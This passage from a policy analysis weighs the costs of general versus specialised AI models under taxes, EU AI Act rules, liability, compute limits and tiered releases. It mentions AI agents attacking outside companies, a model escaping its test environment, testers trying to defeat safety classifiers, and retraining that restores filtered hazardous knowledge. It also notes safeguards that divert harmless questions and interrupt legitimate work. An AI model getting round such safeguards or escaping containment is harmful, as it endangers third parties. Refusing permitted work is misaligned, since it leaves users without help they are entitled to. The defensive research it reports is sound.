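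Strategies that limit autonomy but not breadth fit the cost structure best, because developers can still spread F over many tasks. Buyers forgo the extra wages they would save by leaving a system unsupervised, but where mistakes are expensive, many would keep a person in charge anyway. Where mistakes are less expensive, the limits on autonomy need enforcement. Restricting training would not be enough, because a passive assistant and an autonomous agent can run on the same weights. Inspectors would have to check what each customer allows the model to do.

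## Rules and restrictions that change the cost of generality

A government that wants companies to choose specialised systems can make general models more expensive, make specialised systems cheaper, or ban some systems. In the worked example, 100 specialised systems cost $5 billion, while one general model adapted to the same tasks costs $1.1 billion. A charge on the general model therefore changes a company's choice only if it exceeds $3.9 billion. At 20 tasks, the specialised systems are already $20 million cheaper without a charge.

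The general model's higher running costs reduce the charge needed to offset its advantage. If customers use the systems 110 billion times, at $0.010 per use for the general model and $0.001 for the specialised ones, that advantage falls from $3.9 billion to $2.91 billion.

Once a developer has trained a general model, a tax on training can't affect whether it adapts the model to one more task. A government would have to add more than $49 million to the cost of that adaptation before a specialist trained from scratch became cheaper to develop. A charge of just over $1 million might persuade the developer to distil a model for $2 million instead, but the distilled model would still depend on the general one. Modest charges can therefore change which products companies sell without giving them a reason to stop training general models.

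| Instrument | Term it changes | What would cancel the saving at 100 tasks (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Duties or a tax on each general model | F rises | More than $3.9 billion per model |
| A charge on each task a general model serves | a rises | More than $39 million per task |
| Liability for harm | Running cost rises | More than about $0.026 per use, on the general model only |
| Public money for specialised systems | s falls | More than $39 million per task |
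| A limit on training compute | F falls and a rises | Depends on how far a rises |
| A ban | None, if nobody detects the violation | An expected penalty larger than the saving |

At 100 tasks, if inspectors catch one in four companies that break a ban, the penalty has to exceed $15.6 billion.

### What the EU counts as general

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Its definition, reproduced in *General-purpose AI models* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but does not specify how many tasks.

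The European Commission's guidelines add a rough test based on training computation. According to its *General FAQ*, a model probably qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion weights. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 200 times as much, so the category includes models far cheaper than the one in the worked example.

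Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that a model above the threshold does not count as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech or enlarge images, while a model below it can still qualify if it has broad skills. By the same reasoning, a distilled model that could only translate might be exempt from the duties.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must also test the model against attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can dispute this classification, and the Commission can apply it to a model below the threshold that is equally capable.

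Most of these costs arise once per model, so they belong in F. In the worked example, a compliance bill of up to $29 million would leave the break-even point at 21 tasks. A bill of $20 million would be about 0.5% of the saving at 100 tasks.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on the system's use, not on the breadth of the model. The uses covered include recruitment, credit checks and some medical devices. A company that sells a system for ranking job applicants has to comply whether the system is narrow or runs on a general model, so a and s both rise. If they rise by the same amount, their difference does not change. These rules will take effect later than planned. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

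### Enforcement in Europe

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. If the Commission caught only one violation in 20 and imposed that fine, the expected penalty would be $30 million, so complying with a rule could be worthwhile even if it cost $20 million.

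The same fine would not be enough to enforce a ban on general models. Even if violations were certain to be detected, the $600 million fine would be much less than the $3.9 billion saving. A company would need revenue of $130 billion for a 3% fine to match that saving. Exclusion from the European market could cost a company more than the fine, depending on how much it sells there.

Detection also requires staff, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people. The unit can get outside help through new channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on general models, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

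One of the next inquiries exposed a gap in the Act's coverage of models still in testing. In October 2026 the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents in which their AI agents had attacked outside companies and websites. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. A narrow-AI strategy that aims to stop the training of certain models would need rules that apply earlier.

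### Liability, computing limits and subsidies

Liability raises running costs because a developer should expect more claims as more people use its system. If one use in a million leads to a $10,000 payment, the expected cost is $0.01 per use, or $1.1 billion over 110 billion uses. Even if specialised systems cause no harm, this added cost is well below $2.91 billion. If they cause as much harm as the general model, liability doesn't change the comparison.

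The stricter liability that Aguirre proposes could still change the choice between a general model and a specialist for dangerous tasks. Suppose a general model is used for a billion diagnoses, and its mistakes cause an average of $0.05 in damage per use. Liability would add $50 million to the $11 million cost of adapting and running the model, for a total of $61 million. A specialist that cost $51 million before liability but caused a tenth as much damage would cost $56 million in total. Stricter liability would therefore move some high-stakes tasks to specialists long before it made general models unprofitable. It would deter catastrophes less effectively, because a company cannot pay damages larger than its assets and insurance.

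A limit on training compute reduces the amount a developer can spend on F. But smaller models transfer less knowledge to new tasks, so a rises. Suppose a limit cuts F from $1 billion to $100 million and raises a from $1 million to $40 million. A hundred tasks would then cost $4.1 billion with the general model, still less than the $5 billion for specialised systems. The general model would become cheaper at the eleventh task instead of the twenty-first. With F at $100 million, specialised systems would be cheaper for 100 tasks only if a rose above $49 million. Compute limits are therefore better at restraining the capability of general models than at making companies specialise.

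The EU places extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed 10^25 operations but allows them to continue training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations.

Public funding can instead reduce s, the cost of each specialised system. At 100 tasks, matching the general model's cost would take a subsidy of $39 million per system, or $3.9 billion in total. A smaller subsidy is enough where general training transfers poorly. If a specialist costs $50 million and adapting an existing general model costs $45 million, a government needs to provide only $5 million to make the costs equal. But these are also the tasks where specialists have the best chance of competing without a subsidy.

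Public data would help both kinds of developer unless its owner restricted who could use it. If a public dataset cut s from $50 million to $30 million and a from $1 million to $0.5 million, the general model's saving at 100 tasks would fall by half, to $1.95 billion.

### Prohibiting an output

The EU's newest AI prohibition targets specific outputs rather than generality. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a system that can produce such material is banned only if that is its purpose, or if the provider lacks adequate safeguards and users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes.

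A company can therefore keep selling a general image generator if it cleans the training data, trains the model to refuse, or blocks the output effectively. The safeguards add to F and perhaps to running costs, but the company can still spread its training cost over every permitted use. Fines for breaking this prohibition can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

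### Selling one model with different permissions

A developer can also train a general model once and limit what customers may do with it. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, and both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

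In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or from people trying to distil the model. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos users can do cybersecurity work without that safeguard. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

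All these versions share F. The classifiers cost money to develop and run, but Anthropic charges the same price with or without the cybersecurity safeguards. Users are also worse off because Fable passes most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to the weaker model.

A developer that set out to serve only ordinary customers might still need such restrictions, because shared training can produce hazardous skills that no customer has asked for. The developer then has to pay to control access to them. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It had not explicitly trained them for this task, yet they outperformed models built for work on proteins. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

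Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a single method that would defeat all of Fable's safeguards, without finding one. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief early test, and Anthropic thinks preventing such methods completely is probably impossible.

OpenAI set similar limits on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model can, without step-by-step direction, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the launch version allows defensive work, such as reviewing code for weaknesses, but blocks the creation of attacks. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to the advanced functions and planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

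When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its rules on cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring, and warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

A specialised product can be more dangerous than a restricted general one. In August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on GPT-5.6 Sol. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that the new model can find unknown flaws and develop attacks, and that OpenAI designed it to refuse fewer risky requests. A rule that favoured specialised systems whatever their purpose would favour GPT-5.6-Cyber.

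### Filtering the training data

Restrictions on use leave the restricted abilities in the model, where the developer or a thief could unlock them. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that could help someone develop a biological weapon, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and processed 550 billion tokens.

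They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small language model examined the flagged documents in the final stage and removed only those it judged dangerous, about 5% of the total. Running this model took an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training.

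The researchers tested the resulting models with questions about hazardous biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also used a second format that did not show the model all the possible answers together, and in that format the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent overall loss on tests of common sense, reading, and general knowledge outside biology.

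The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. One safeguard tested for comparison also failed quickly when the researchers trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, but the same training did not give the filtered models the removed knowledge.

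If filtering used the same share of computation in a larger model, it would add less than $10 million to the hypothetical F of $1 billion. That is a small amount to spend on removing a dangerous skill, but restoring the skill might also be cheap. The retraining in these tests used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and took roughly 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good text would be harder. The research dataset they used and its tests together cost more than $200,000 to make.

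A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, and the filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text reduced this problem, but no defence in the study withstood retraining and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could make use of this weakness by connecting the filtered model to a database of the removed knowledge only for trusted customers.

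O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They discuss other experiments from 2025 in which filtering toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick. Planning and persuasion appear throughout ordinary writing, so a developer would probably struggle to filter them out without losing much else. Using filtering to turn a general model into only a translator would be self-defeating, because good translation needs broad knowledge.

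The tested models were also far less capable than those that companies now sell. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from what remains.

### Loopholes, small firms and reversals

A company can try to avoid any definition of generality, for example by stopping training just below 10^23 operations or by calling a broad model a transcription tool. The EU's threshold is only a guide, so neither should work if regulators test what the model can do. Testing is harder to evade than a numerical limit, but it takes more staff and leaves room for argument about what counts as a wide range of tasks.

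A developer could also keep a general model private and sell only narrow products made with it. The guidelines partly address this by treating a model as on the market if its provider uses it in internal processes essential to a product or service for others. A court might still have to decide whether distilling a narrow product from the general model is such a process.

Under the rules for modified models, a company that retrains another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is 33 times what the draft treaty would allow for further training. The threshold is this high because a lower one would burden the many small companies that adapt general models to particular jobs.

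Compliance costs can favour large firms for a similar reason. A $20 million bill adds $0.2 million per task for a developer with 100 tasks and $2 million per task for one with 10. Rules that imposed the same cost on every specialised system would do more harm, because compliance would cost $2 billion for 100 specialised systems and $20 million for one general model. This would raise the saving from generality from $3.9 billion to $5.88 billion.

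The EU limits this problem by exempting narrow models and reserving its heaviest duties for models that are already expensive to train. It also exempts many free, open-source models from documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. If compliance costs still reduced the number of companies developing general-purpose models, regulators would have fewer companies to watch, but customers would depend more on those that remained.

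Governments and companies can also lift restrictions once they become inconvenient. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The government lifted the controls 18 days later (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). An interruption that short costs a company less than 5% of a year's sales and gives it little reason to train a different kind of model.

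Companies have commercial reasons to loosen their own limits. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, and cybersecurity customers want the functions OpenAI has restricted.

Being able to reverse a restriction also has advantages. A government can act quickly on uncertain evidence if it can correct a mistake later, and a developer can give defenders access to a dangerous skill before trusting the public with it. But a rule meant to change what companies train has to last as long as they expect to use the model. If a general model is useful for four years, a charge of $1.5 billion a year costs its developer $6 billion, more than the $3.9 billion the developer saves at 100 tasks. If the developer expects the government to repeal the charge after two years, it expects to pay only $3 billion and will train the general model anyway.
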